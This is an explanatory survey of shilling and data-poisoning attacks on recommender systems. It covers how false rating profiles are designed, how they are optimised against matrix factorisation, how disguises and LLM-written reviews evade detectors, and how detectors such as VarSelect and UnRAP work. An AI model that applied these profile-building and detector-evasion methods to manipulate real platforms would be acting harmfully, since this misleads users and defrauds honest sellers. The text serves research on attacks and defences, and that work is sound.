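The bandwagon profile relies on a few bestsellers getting a large share of all ratings. An author who wants to promote a book could give top marks to it and to *The Da Vinci Code*, which so many readers have rated that the false account will have a book in common with a large part of the membership. The only information needed is a newspaper's bestseller list. According to Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, this works nearly as well as the average profile.

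So keeping item averages secret would give little protection. *Recommender Systems: Attack Types and Strategies* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2005) also found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew little about the domain.

### The segment attack on item-based methods

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method, partly because it resisted their attacks better. But they had tested it with profiles that suited the user-based method. Burke and colleagues argued in 2005 that an attack on an item-based system would need a different design, because the attacker has to make the target film's ratings resemble those of films the intended audience likes.

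The systems in these experiments compared films using adjusted cosine similarity. For each person who has rated both films, this measure multiplies the two ratings' deviations from that person's mean. It then adds up the products and scales the total to lie between −1 and +1. In a random profile, the target's rating is 1.4 stars above the profile's mean, but any other film's rating is above or below the mean about equally often, so over many profiles the products mostly cancel. An average profile is slightly better at raising the target's similarity to well-liked films. If the profile's mean is 3.6 and its rating for a well-liked film is 4.1, the product is 1.4 × 0.5, or 0.7.

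A segment profile makes this product much larger. Suppose it rates 20 films, giving five stars to the target and three horror classics and one star to the other 16. Its mean is 1.8, so the target and the classics each have a deviation of +3.2. The product for the target and each classic is 3.2 × 3.2, or about 10.2, nearly 15 times what the average profile contributed. The product for the target and each of the other 16 films is 3.2 × (−0.8), or about −2.6, which makes the target less similar to those films. When the system predicts a horror fan's rating of the target, it now relies on that fan's high ratings of the classics.

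Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, tested this on a smaller MovieLens data set, with 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films. They aimed the attack at users who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack raised the target film's predicted rating and hit ratio much more for these users than for users in general. It also worked on an audience defined by Harrison Ford films. More narrowly defined audiences were easier to influence, but even people who shared a liking for only two of the horror films were strongly affected.

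Williams and colleagues found that the segment attack raised item-based predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 stars when false profiles equaled 1% of the user base, or about ten accounts. Lam and Riedl's 100 average profiles, about 1.3% of their larger user base, had raised predictions by 0.47 stars across all users. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but the segment attacker also needed far less information. Even under the segment attack, the user-based method was still more vulnerable than the item-based one.

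Greg Linden (2007), in the blog post *Attacking recommender systems*, argued that personalisation reduces the incentive to cheat. A manipulated list of the most popular articles reaches everyone, whereas false profiles in a recommender affect only the users who have them as neighbours. This is a good argument about someone who wants the largest possible audience. But a seller of horror films gains little by reaching people who hate horror, and the segment attack concentrates its effect on likely buyers.

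Mobasher and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, concluded that both methods were "highly vulnerable to specific attack models". They still found the item-based method far more robust overall, according to the passages Linden quotes. Both findings can hold because overall robustness is an average over attacks, and an attacker can choose the one that works. They thought a hybrid might do better by also using descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre, which false users can't change by rating the film.

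### How far the results carry

All of these experiments used fixed sets of ratings. Nobody saw the altered recommendations, so the results leave out any honest ratings that would have followed or corrected them. The experiments also used algorithms from the early 2000s. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) reports, from theory and experiments, that common nearest-neighbour methods were highly susceptible to manipulation but some other kinds of collaborative filtering were relatively robust. Later attackers targeted matrix factorisation and used optimisation to compute their false ratings.

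User-based systems still seem vulnerable. A researcher interviewed for Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* reports that as few as 500 false profiles can affect a user-based system, while an item-based system takes considerably more. Companies rarely publish data on attacks, for fear of helping attackers, so outsiders can't easily check how well such figures apply to a working service.

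Lam and Riedl's attacker also faced no defender and made no effort to save money or hide. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, later examined how the number of inserted ratings affects an attacker's gains after accounting for the attack's cost. The 2004 attack was very expensive by that standard. Each invented user rated about 25 times as many films as the typical member, and a hundred of them added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as the data set already held. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily catch the invented users by looking for accounts with an unreasonable number of ratings.

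A more careful attacker could avoid that check, because the DePaul researchers found that an average profile could work just as well against the user-based method when it rated only a small subset of the films. Such a profile would look like an ordinary member to an operator who only counted ratings. To detect it, the operator would have to examine which films it had rated and what scores it had given them.

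## Finding false profiles by their statistical pattern

A program that invents ratings needs rules for choosing and scoring films, and simple rules leave patterns that real members rarely produce. Keeping false profiles short helps attackers avoid notice and can also make an attack more effective. In *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits*, Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020) ran random attacks on MovieLens data and found that adding more ratings to each false profile could reduce the number of people who saw the target film in their lists.

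### Signs in a single profile

Rating deviation from mean agreement, a measure from 2005, captures how far a user's ratings lie from each film's average. It gives more weight to disagreements about films that few people have rated:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of films the user has rated, $\bar r_i$ is a film's average rating and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. Giving five stars to a film that averages two adds 3/10 to the sum if the film has ten ratings, but 3/1000 if it has a thousand. This weighting makes sense because films with few ratings are the easiest to push. A companion measure averages a user's similarity to their closest neighbours. False profiles tend to score high on it because attackers design them to resemble as many people as possible.

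The DePaul researchers used measures like these in supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of false and real profiles. They added measures suited to particular attacks, such as the gap between a profile's rating of its target and its average rating of other films, which helps to identify bandwagon profiles. Their best detector, a support vector machine (a program that learns a boundary between two groups), found nearly all the false profiles in an average attack equal to 1% of the user base. Once the researchers removed every profile it flagged, attacks smaller than 10% no longer moved the target's predicted rating.

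They also removed some honest users, which raised the mean absolute error by up to 0.05 stars. Lam and Riedl's 100 average profiles had raised it by only 0.019 stars. The data sets differ, but an operator who looked only at average error might conclude that the defence was worse than the attack.

Supervised detectors also need examples of the attacks they will face. Mehta (2007) argued in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* that existing detectors required a lot of training data and still had low precision. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are false, and recall is the share of false accounts that the detector flags.

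### Treating users as variables

Between 2007 and 2009, Mehta and colleagues developed VarSelect, an alternative that needs no labelled examples. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising a table with many columns. PCA finds a few weighted combinations of the columns, called principal components, that account for as much of the variation as possible. Statisticians also use it to decide which columns they can drop. People are usually the rows in such a table, but VarSelect makes each user a column and each film a row. It then flags as suspicious the users whose columns could most easily be dropped.

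The detector first subtracts each user's mean from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation, so that generous and harsh raters are on the same scale. Films the user has not rated count as zero. It then computes the covariance between every pair of users, which measures how far their ratings rise and fall together over the whole catalogue of *M* films:

$$S_{u,v} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} z_{u,i}\,z_{v,i}$$

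where $z_{u,i}$ is a standardised rating. A film that only one of the two has rated adds nothing to the sum.

The first principal component is the list of weights *x*, one per user, that makes $x^{T}Sx$ as large as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. Users whose ratings vary together with those of many others get large weights. Each later component does the same for the variation that the earlier ones don't account for. VarSelect adds up each user's squared weights on the first few components, usually three to five, and flags the users with the smallest totals.

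Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have a covariance of 0.6 with each other, and two false accounts have a covariance of 0.1 with them and with each other. If every account has a variance of 1, the first component gives each real user a weight of 0.56 and each false account a weight of 0.15. The squares are 0.32 and 0.02, so one component is enough to rank the false accounts last in this small example.

Myasuka's *PCA_Detector*, an open-source version of the method, likewise picks out users with low covariance. False profiles can have low covariance even though researchers often describe them as highly correlated with each other, because correlation usually covers only the films that both users rated, and two false profiles may have very few of those. In the small MovieLens data set, a profile that rates 3% of the films has about 50 ratings, and two such profiles that choose their films at random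 have about 1.5 in common on average, besides the target. Their ratings of those films may agree closely, yet their covariance over all 1,682 films is tiny. Real members have more films in common because they concentrate on the popular ones.

The main tests added 94 false profiles of the "average" type to that data set's 943 users, an attack size of 10%. VarSelect identified them very well, and it did about as well against random profiles, bandwagon profiles and a mixture of all three types. A rival method from the same project sorted users into clusters and flagged the tightest one. It chose the wrong cluster about a fifth of the time, which limited its average recall to 80%.

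But the researchers gave both methods the number of false profiles to look for. An operator wouldn't know that number, and VarSelect always flags as many users as it is set to flag. In a related experiment, the researchers fixed the number at 7% of the user base. With 943 users, that means 66 flagged accounts, so precision can't exceed 14% if only nine accounts are false. If there is no attack, all 66 flagged accounts belong to honest users.

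UnRAP, another unsupervised detector, avoids this problem by looking for the target film. It gives each user a score borrowed from research on gene activity:

$$H_v(u) = \frac{\sum_i (d_{u,i}-d_i)^2}{\sum_i d_{u,i}^2}$$

Here $d_{u,i}$ is the gap between the user's rating of a film and that user's mean rating, and $d_i$ is the gap between the film's average and the average of all ratings. The score is the share of variation in a user's ratings that remains after allowing for how much everyone else likes each film. It is low for users who follow the consensus and high for users who rate at random. UnRAP takes the ten users with the highest scores and finds the film they rated most differently from their usual ratings. It then works down the ranking in groups of ten until a group's total deviation on that film reaches zero. The users it has passed become suspects, except those who never rated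 the film or whose ratings of it deviate in the opposite direction.

### Profiles designed to differ

These detectors rely on attackers taking shortcuts. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, designed profiles that had little in common. Their main targets were recommenders that group similar users into clusters and make predictions from each cluster's average ratings. Cheng and Hurley argued that such systems had resisted earlier attacks only because nobody had designed an attack for them.

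Mass-produced profiles tend to land in the same cluster and affect only people the system compares with that cluster, while varied profiles can spread across many clusters. In a MovieLens test with false profiles equal to 5% of the user base, the varied attack produced 40% more predictions of four stars or higher than the system made with no attack. Ordinary average profiles produced only about 10% more. Cheng and Hurley also found that an attacker could easily disguise the varied profiles to avoid PCA-based detection while keeping them effective.

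Disguises usually weaken an attack slightly, according to Sundar and colleagues, who describe several that attackers can add to ordinary profiles:

| Disguise | What the attacker changes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Adds a random amount to each rating in some profiles | The rule that produced the scores |
| User shifting | Raises or lowers different ratings in different groups of profiles | The profiles' similarity to each other |
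| Target shifting | Gives the target four stars instead of five, or two instead of one | The extreme rating |
| Average over popular | Chooses the other films from the most popular ones | The random choice of films |
| Mixed attack | Uses several profile types for the same target | The signature of any one type |

The average over popular attack is particularly hard for VarSelect to detect. The false profiles rate the same popular films as real members, so they have more films in common with real profiles and their covariance rises. The attack loses little of its effect, because popular films also connect a profile to the most people.

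Researchers responded with detectors for this disguise. One modelled both which films people choose and how they rate them. Another gave less weight to very popular films, as text search does with very common words, and then trained a support vector machine on the results. It found the disguised profiles in MovieLens data with high precision and recall. But an attacker who learns how a detector works can adapt again. In early tests of a detector that filtered each user's neighbours, an attacker who knew its criteria could avoid it by accepting a somewhat weaker attack.

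### Graphs and language models

A group of false profiles may still be detectable after each one is changed a little. A graph-based detector represents accounts as points and similarities as links, and searches for a set of accounts that are unusually similar to each other. One such detector merged points step by step to find the group. It outperformed UnRAP on the small MovieLens data set and also worked well against average-over-popular profiles. Cheng and Hurley's low-similarity profiles should be harder for it to detect, since they have fewer strong links to each other.

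All the detectors described so far use only ratings, with no information about the films themselves. LoRec, introduced in 2024, also uses a language model's general knowledge to judge how likely a user is to be a fraudster. A language model can learn from text that *Alien* and *Jaws* appeal to some of the same people, so it may help to recognise a history that makes little sense as one person's taste. LoRec works with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of their earlier ones. It reduces suspects' influence on training without deleting them.

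Older techniques such as PCA are still in use. In a 2025 interview with Data Skeptic, a researcher described PCA as one way to find suspicious patterns of behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 46 papers on defences and divides the methods into those that filter out false data before training and those that make training more robust. It points out that attackers who follow a fixed procedure become easy to detect once defenders have worked it out, which is why newer attacks adapt to the system they target.

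### Tests with simulated attackers

Most of the evidence comes from attacks that researchers generated themselves, because labelled examples of real attacks are scarce. Good results are not very surprising when a detector only has to distinguish film enthusiasts' ratings from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The tests also treat everyone in the original data as honest, so if a detector correctly flagged a false profile there, it would be counted as an error.

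*Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* is an exception. It searched real users of Amazon.cn, Amazon's Chinese shop, for groups that worked together to promote or suppress products. It measured several features of each group's behaviour and used PCA to rank the groups by how suspicious they looked. This is a more realistic test than adding random profiles to MovieLens. But an investigator who checked the highest-ranked groups could measure only the detector's precision near the top of the list. To measure recall, they would also have to find the groups it missed.

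### Why many flagged accounts are honest

A detector that classifies most accounts correctly can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a service has one million accounts, 1% of which are false, and a detector catches 95% of the false accounts but also flags 2% of the honest ones. The detector flags 9,500 false accounts and 19,800 honest ones, so about 32% of the flagged accounts are false.

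In the MovieLens experiment, with 94 false profiles and 943 real users, the same detector would catch about 89 false profiles and wrongly flag about 19 people, for a precision of more than 80%. Its precision is higher there only because false accounts are far more common in the experiment than on the large service. To reach 90% precision on the large service while still catching 95% of the false accounts, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest user in a thousand.

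Checking which item the suspected accounts have in common can make detection much more precise. Suppose 500 of the false accounts push one film, which also has 1,000 honest ratings. At the same error rates, the detector flags 475 false accounts and 20 honest ones among the people who rated it, and precision rises to 96%. If the film has 100,000 honest ratings, the detector flags 2,000 honest people and precision falls to 19%. The check therefore works best on obscure items, which also most need protection.

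That calculation assumes the detector's mistakes are spread evenly among films, but they probably aren't. Someone who loves obscure films that other people dislike has a high deviation from mean agreement. In the original example, Eva has rated only *Stalker*, which no one else has rated, so her covariance with every other user is zero and VarSelect would rank her as more suspicious than many false accounts. The honest audience for a cult film may include many people like her.

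Removing these people also harms others who share their taste. A fan of mainstream comedies who loses one neighbour has thousands of others, while a fan of slow Soviet science fiction may have only a few. The average error hardly shows this loss because users with rare tastes contribute few of the ratings. Filtering can also reduce accuracy more broadly. The detector that filtered each user's neighbours raised the mean absolute error by around 10% when there was no attack.

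### Reducing weight instead of deleting

Operators can give suspicious accounts less weight instead of removing them. An honest person with unusual taste then keeps some influence, and the operator does not have to be certain which accounts are false. A natural choice is to weight each account by the chance that it is honest. In the example with a million accounts, flagged accounts would get a weight of about 0.68, so the false ones would keep about two-thirds of their influence. An attacker could make up for that by opening about 50% more accounts.

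Down-weighting also reverses a smaller share of the damage than the share of weight it removes. When a false account copied Ana's ratings and gave *Amélie* one star, her predicted rating for the film fell from 3.36 to 2.60. Halving the account's weight raises the prediction only to 2.88, because Ana has just two other neighbours for the film and the copy still resembles her closely.

Down-weighting a suspicious account does nothing when that account is the only neighbour who has rated a film. The user-based formula divides by the total weight of the neighbours, so a single neighbour's weight cancels out. The false account that gave *Stalker* five stars still produces a prediction of 4.5 for Ana, whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. The operator can fix this by adding a constant to the denominator, which pulls predictions with little support towards the user's mean. With a constant of 1 and a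 weight of 0.1 for the suspicious account, the prediction falls to about 3.1. The constant would also lower predictions that rest on one honest fan's praise, so a good new film would need more ratings before the system recommended it.

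## Optimised false ratings against matrix factorisation

The false profiles described so far follow rules that researchers guessed would work and then tested, such as rating bestsellers highly to give a false account many neighbours. A trained matrix factorisation model is the solution to a minimisation problem, so an attacker who can write down that problem can calculate, rather than guess, which false ratings would change the solution most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this for two standard versions of matrix factorisation in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*.

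### One optimisation inside another

The operator picks the factors that best fit all the ratings, including any false ones. The attacker picks the false ratings, but cares only about the predictions of the model that the operator will then train on them. If $M$ stands for the honest ratings and $\tilde M$ for the false ones, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde M}\; R\big(\hat M(\Theta^*)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta} L(\Theta;\,M,\tilde M)$$

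Here $L$ is the regularised squared error over both sets of ratings, $\Theta^*$ is the set of factors that minimises it, $\hat M$ is the resulting table of predictions for honest users, and $R$ is a score that measures how well those predictions serve the attacker. This is a two-level, or bi-level, optimisation. The attacker cannot try every option, because even ten false users who can only click or not click on each of 100 items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories between them.

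Li and colleagues limit the number of false users, the number of items each may rate and the size of each rating. Within those limits, the attacker may have one of several goals. An availability attack tries to make the whole system useless, so its score is the total squared change in the predictions for cells that nobody has filled in:

$$R^{\text{av}} = \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}} \big(\hat r'_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\big)^2$$

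where $\hat r$ is the prediction without the attack and $\hat r'$ the prediction with it. The score compares two sets of predictions because nobody knows the true ratings for those cells.

An integrity attack aims at a chosen set of items $J$, and gives each one a weight:

$$R^{\text{in}} = \sum_{u}\sum_{j\in J} w_j\,\hat r'_{u,j}$$

A positive weight makes it a push attack, and a negative weight makes it a nuke attack. A hybrid attack adds the two scores together as $\mu_1 R^{\text{av}} + \mu_2 R^{\text{in}}$. A negative $\mu_1$ rewards the attacker for pushing the target while leaving all other predictions unchanged. Lam and Riedl's invented users had also barely changed the average error, but that was not a goal of their design.

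### How an item responds to one false rating

The attacker needs to know how the trained model would change if one false rating changed slightly. The answer comes from the optimality conditions, which are equations that hold when no small adjustment to the factors can reduce the training error any further. For item *i* the condition is

$$\lambda q_i = \sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i} \big(r_{u,i}-q_i^{T}p_u\big)\,p_u$$

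The penalty on the left pulls the item's factors towards zero, and the unexplained part of each rating on the right pulls them away. If a false account *f* alters its rating, the item's factors have to move until the two sides balance again. Li and colleagues derive the size of that move:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{f,i}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i} p_u p_u^{T}\Big)^{-1} p_f$$

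where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum in brackets grows with every person who has rated the item, so its inverse shrinks and each rating counts for less.

For example, suppose a model has one factor, every user's factor is fixed at 1, and λ is 1. A film's factor is then the sum of its ratings divided by one more than the number of ratings. On a scale centred on zero, four honest ratings of −1 give −4/5, or −0.8. Three false ratings of +2 raise this to (−4 + 6)/8, or +0.25, so a film that every honest user disliked now appears slightly better than average. If 100 honest users had rated it −1, its factor would start at −100/101, or −0.99, and the same three false ratings would raise it only to −94/104, or −0.90.

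When a model has several factors, the effect of a false rating also depends on the direction of the account's factor vector. Suppose a model has one factor for comedy and one for horror, and a film's ratings come from nine accounts with a comedy factor of 1 and one account with a horror factor of 1. With λ again at 1, an extra star from one of the comedy accounts raises the film's comedy factor by 1/10, while an extra star from the horror account raises its horror factor by 1/2. An attacker can therefore change the film's factors most with each rating by imitating a kind of viewer who has hardly rated the film.

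An account's position depends on its ratings of items other than the target, so an attacker has to choose those ratings as carefully as the target's. The segment attack used the same idea when its fake accounts rated horror classics along with the target, but its designers had to guess which films would work.

These formulas are approximate because they hold the factors of honest users fixed. Real retraining would adjust the factors of everyone who had rated the film, which would in turn change the factors of other films.

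### Two ways of choosing the ratings

Projected gradient ascent starts with random false ratings and trains the model on them. It then uses the formulas to find which way to change each false rating to raise the attacker's score, and takes a small step in that direction. Any rating that has left the permitted scale is moved back within it, and the model is trained again. These steps repeat until the ratings settle. The method optimises the ratings but not the choice of items, because finding the best set of items is a much harder problem. Each false user rates items picked at random, which is not how real people choose films.

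The other version, based on stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, imitates normal users. It draws a starting value for each false rating from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the item's honest ratings. At every step, the program adjusts the rating to serve the attacker's goal, moves it back toward the mean, and adds a little random noise. A constant β sets how much weight the attacker's goal gets. At the end, each account keeps only its most extreme ratings. Because the means count missing ratings as zeros, rarely rated films tend to stay near zero and drop out, which probably leaves the accounts with films that real members also rate.

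Li and colleagues compared both attacks with a uniform attack, which gives random ratings to random films, on a MovieLens data set with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. Gradient ascent changed the predictions most. But a t-test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, showed that its accounts chose films differently from normal users (p below 0.05). The imitating version did slightly less damage, and the same test found no clear difference between its accounts and real ones (p about 0.7). Both did more damage than the uniform attack and were better at moving the average predicted rating of one chosen film.

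A p-value of 0.7 means only that this test found no sign of a difference. It is also weak evidence in the attack's favour, because Li and colleagues chose a β of 0.6 after looking at how the p-value varied with β. An attacker can prepare for a known test in this way, but an operator could run a different one.

### How much should the attacker know?

To do these calculations, the attacker needs everyone's ratings, the training algorithm and its settings. In NIPS's published reviews of *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), three of the six reviewers questioned this requirement. One called it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the algorithm and thought the paper should probably be rejected. Another asked what an attacker could do with part of the data or only summary statistics. Lam and Riedl had assumed an attacker with roughly that much information.

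Li and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They point out that an insider could leak the algorithm, and an operator who had counted on secrecy would then have underestimated the danger. The most confident reviewer accepted this after reading their response, reasoning that security research normally studies the worst case and that the average case can be no worse. The reviewer still thought that the most powerful attacks are those that need the least.

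The worst-case argument is right about what a defender should assume, but it doesn't show that the measured damage is the worst possible. Gradient ascent picks items at random, relies on approximate gradients and may stop short of the best solution. An attacker with the same knowledge and a better method could do more damage, so a system that survives this attack may still fail against another. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) argued in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* that existing optimised attacks were weaker because they ignored how the trained parameters depend on the false data. Li and colleagues' formulas do include part of that dependence, since they account for how the parameters for items and false users respond.

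The reviewer who had accepted the worst-case argument also criticised the results, noting that optimised attacks meant to increase error across the system hardly beat random ratings until false users made up 10% or even 15% of the total. On a service with 138,000 members, 10% is 13,800 accounts. Few people could create that many, and fewer would do so only to make everyone's recommendations slightly worse.

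### Aiming at the list

Promoting one item takes far fewer accounts. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, set out to maximise the target's hit ratio in top-10 lists. An item is either on a list or off it, so the hit ratio has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow. Fang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function of the gap between the target's predicted rating and the ratings of the items already on the list:

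$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

where $x$ is the listed item's predicted rating minus the target's, and $b$ is a small constant. The function is steepest where the two are almost level. The calculation therefore concentrates on people whose lists the target nearly reaches and spends little on people who would never see it.

They also tuned the false profiles to 400 influential users instead of everybody. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one rating disappeared, without retraining the model. For a rating by user *k* of item *j*, the estimated change in user *o*'s prediction for target *t* is

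$$\Delta\hat r_{o,t}\approx \frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat r_{o,t}^{\,T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{k,j}$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $\ell_{k,j}$ is the training loss for the rating in question, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves around its minimum. A user's influence on the target is the sum of the sizes of these changes over all of that user's ratings and over everyone whose prediction they affect. The attack then chooses items for the false users to rate according to how much each would help the attack, and draws the scores from each item's normal range.

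In the main tests the attacker again had full knowledge. The Yelp data contained 504,713 ratings of 25,229 businesses by 11,534 users, and the targets were ten items picked at random. Without an attack, 0.15% of users saw a target in their top 10. Each cell below gives the hit ratio under attack, in per cent, and then the hit ratio after a detector had removed the accounts it suspected:

| False users | Gradient ascent | Imitation of normal users | Fang and colleagues |
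|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 6.4 → 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 16.2 → 0.6 | 17.6 → 2.8 | 22.6 → 4.7 |
| 1% | 41.6 → 11.4 | 41.0 → 15.9 | 44.2 → 18.3 |
| 3% | 49.2 → 33.0 | 51.3 → 36.7 | 54.3 → 39.7 |

With 0.5% false users, or about 58 accounts, the new attack raised the hit ratio 150-fold. It far outperformed the older methods when there were few false accounts, but had little advantage at 3%.

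The detector was a support vector machine that used six measures of each profile, including its deviation from mean agreement. It stopped most of the smaller attacks, including the imitation that had passed Li and colleagues' t-test, but was much less effective against attacks of 3%. Fang and colleagues trained it separately for each attack on 800 examples of that attack's false users, which an operator facing a new attack would not have.

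In a further test, the attacker saw only part of the ratings and did not know how many factors the model used. The attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer ratings, but it still beat the imitating version. A wrong guess about the number of factors made little difference.

### Practising on a stand-in

An attacker who doesn't know the operator's model can train a different one on publicly available ratings, optimise the false profiles against it, and hope that they also work on the real system. Tang and colleagues call this second model a surrogate. They warn that tests in which the surrogate and the real model are identical may be a poor guide to realistic attacks.

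*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests on MovieLens how much weaker such an attack is when the real system uses a different model from the one the attack was tuned on. The attacker knew the data but not the model, and controlled false accounts equal in number to 1% of the real ones. An existing gradient attack, tuned on a matrix-factorisation model, increased hits for the targets by 32% when the real system used the same model, and by between 16% and 22% when it used one of three other kinds of recommender.

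Xie and colleagues recover some of this loss by tuning the profiles against the slightly altered versions of the surrogate that best resist the attack. In tests on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, 4.2% of users saw at least one of five targets in their top 20 with no attack, 4.9% with the ordinary attack and 6.4% with the improved one. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's theorem, which assumes that the real model's factors lie close to the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful because rotating all of a model's factors can move them far from where they were without changing its predictions.

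In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of accounts instead. Their attacker knows part of the data but not the model, and controls at most 0.1% of users. The false profiles first promote a trigger item, which is easy to recommend to the chosen audience. They also contain the target, so the model learns to associate the two items, and some of the trigger's promotion carries over to the target.

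On Amazon book data, where a direct attack achieved nothing, five false accounts raised the target's hit ratio in a group of similar users from zero to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%. The reported rates for this group are all multiples of about 0.095%, or one person in 1,050. If that is the size of the group, five accounts reached four people and ten reached about twelve. In a random third of users, who had less in common, the hit ratio with ten accounts was 0.40%. The result shows that a handful of accounts can change recommendations when data are sparse, but reaching twelve readers would be worth little to an attacker.

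The evidence that the attack is hard to catch is mixed too. Mao and colleagues measure detection by the chance that a detector ranks a false account as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, so it usually ranked false accounts as less suspicious than honest ones. An operator who noticed this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72. Its score fell to 0.61 when only 30% of the false profiles contained both items, but the attack's hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform would add obstacles they did not test, such as registration costs and bot detection.

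### Profiles that come with reviews

A five-star rating with no text may look odd on Amazon or Yelp, and some recommenders also use the review text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, used a language model to write a review for each false rating. They gave it real reviews as examples and varied the style, so that one account might sound like a parent and another like an expert. The attacker did not know the real model, but knew either all or half of the ratings and reviews.

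The main tests used false accounts equal to 3% of users. On Amazon data about musical instruments, the attack put the target in 63% of the top-10 lists made by a matrix-factorisation model, compared with 39% for gradient ascent and 26% for random profiles. With half of the data, it still reached 58%. Against a recommender that reads reviews, false accounts equal to 0.5% of users, or about seven accounts, raised the hit ratio from zero to 33%.

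Better reviews seem to help only indirectly against matrix factorisation, which doesn't use them. The attacker's surrogate does use reviews, so it can learn more from limited data about which users like which items, and it gives better guidance on which items to rate. When Yang and colleagues removed the example reviews, the hit ratio against matrix factorisation fell from 63% to 56%. When they removed the surrogate's guidance, it fell to 47%.

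The evidence that the fake accounts would escape notice is weaker. A language model rated their reviews as more natural than those from an older method, and a plot showed the false profiles scattered among real ones. But the plot came from the same detector that the attack was trained to fool.

*TH-GNN* (2026), which presents a detector for false profiles run by language models, reports that an attack with matching reviews and ratings evaded every detector that checked only the reviews or only the ratings for anomalies. An operator could instead check whether text, scores and timing are consistent, but the generated reviews and ratings were more consistent with each other than those of earlier fakes.

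### Why the measured effects differ so much

In Fang and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent with 1% false users raised the hit ratio on Yelp from 0.15% to 42%. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the same attack with the same share of false users raised it on MovieLens from 6.1% to 6.7%. The one-factor example suggests that the results differ because an item's factors depend on how many people rated that item, not on the total number of users.

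| Experiment | The attacker knows | False accounts | Average ratings per item | Hit ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp | Ratings and model | 58 (0.5%) | 20 | 0.15% → 22.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, Amazon music | Ratings and model | 44 (0.5%) | 6 | 0.17% → 15.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, Amazon instruments | Ratings and reviews | 7 (0.5%) | 11 | 0% → 33.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | Part of the ratings | 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 0% → 1.1% of one group |
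| Xie and colleagues, MovieLens | Ratings | 60 (1%) | 70 | 6.1% → 7.8% |

The false accounts outnumbered the average business's honest raters by almost three to one on Yelp, but were fewer than the average film's honest ratings on MovieLens. The model in the MovieLens test also learned from implicit feedback and treated every empty cell in the user-item matrix as weak evidence of dislike, so thousands of users who had never interacted with a film counteracted the false accounts promoting it.

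The pattern is loose, since the lists differ in length, the instruments data has only 900 items competing for places, and Mao and colleagues chose targets that were more popular than average. Still, a percentage of users is a poor guide to risk. If a service grows from ten thousand members to ten million, 1% becomes a thousand times as many accounts, but the score of a new product with six ratings is about as easy to change as before. Getting that product onto many people's lists may be harder, because more items compete for places.

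### Attackers who see even less

Some work from 2026 drops the assumption that the attacker can collect ratings. *AlignPoison* (2026) studies generative recommenders, which produce the next recommendation piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Its attacker can see the catalogue and query the live system with any invented history, but has no real user's history and no data on item popularity. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) gives its attacker some of the ratings data, a few false accounts and a limited number of queries to a recommender built on a language model, while the model and its instructions stay secret. In both cases the system's answers replace some of the knowledge that Li and colleagues had to assume. An operator can limit or monitor such queries, but every customer must still be able to see recommendations.

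In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which a central program directs software agents that switch roles as the attack proceeds. With the same number of false accounts, it promoted targets better than earlier attacks across several kinds of recommender and made the detectors they tested less effective.

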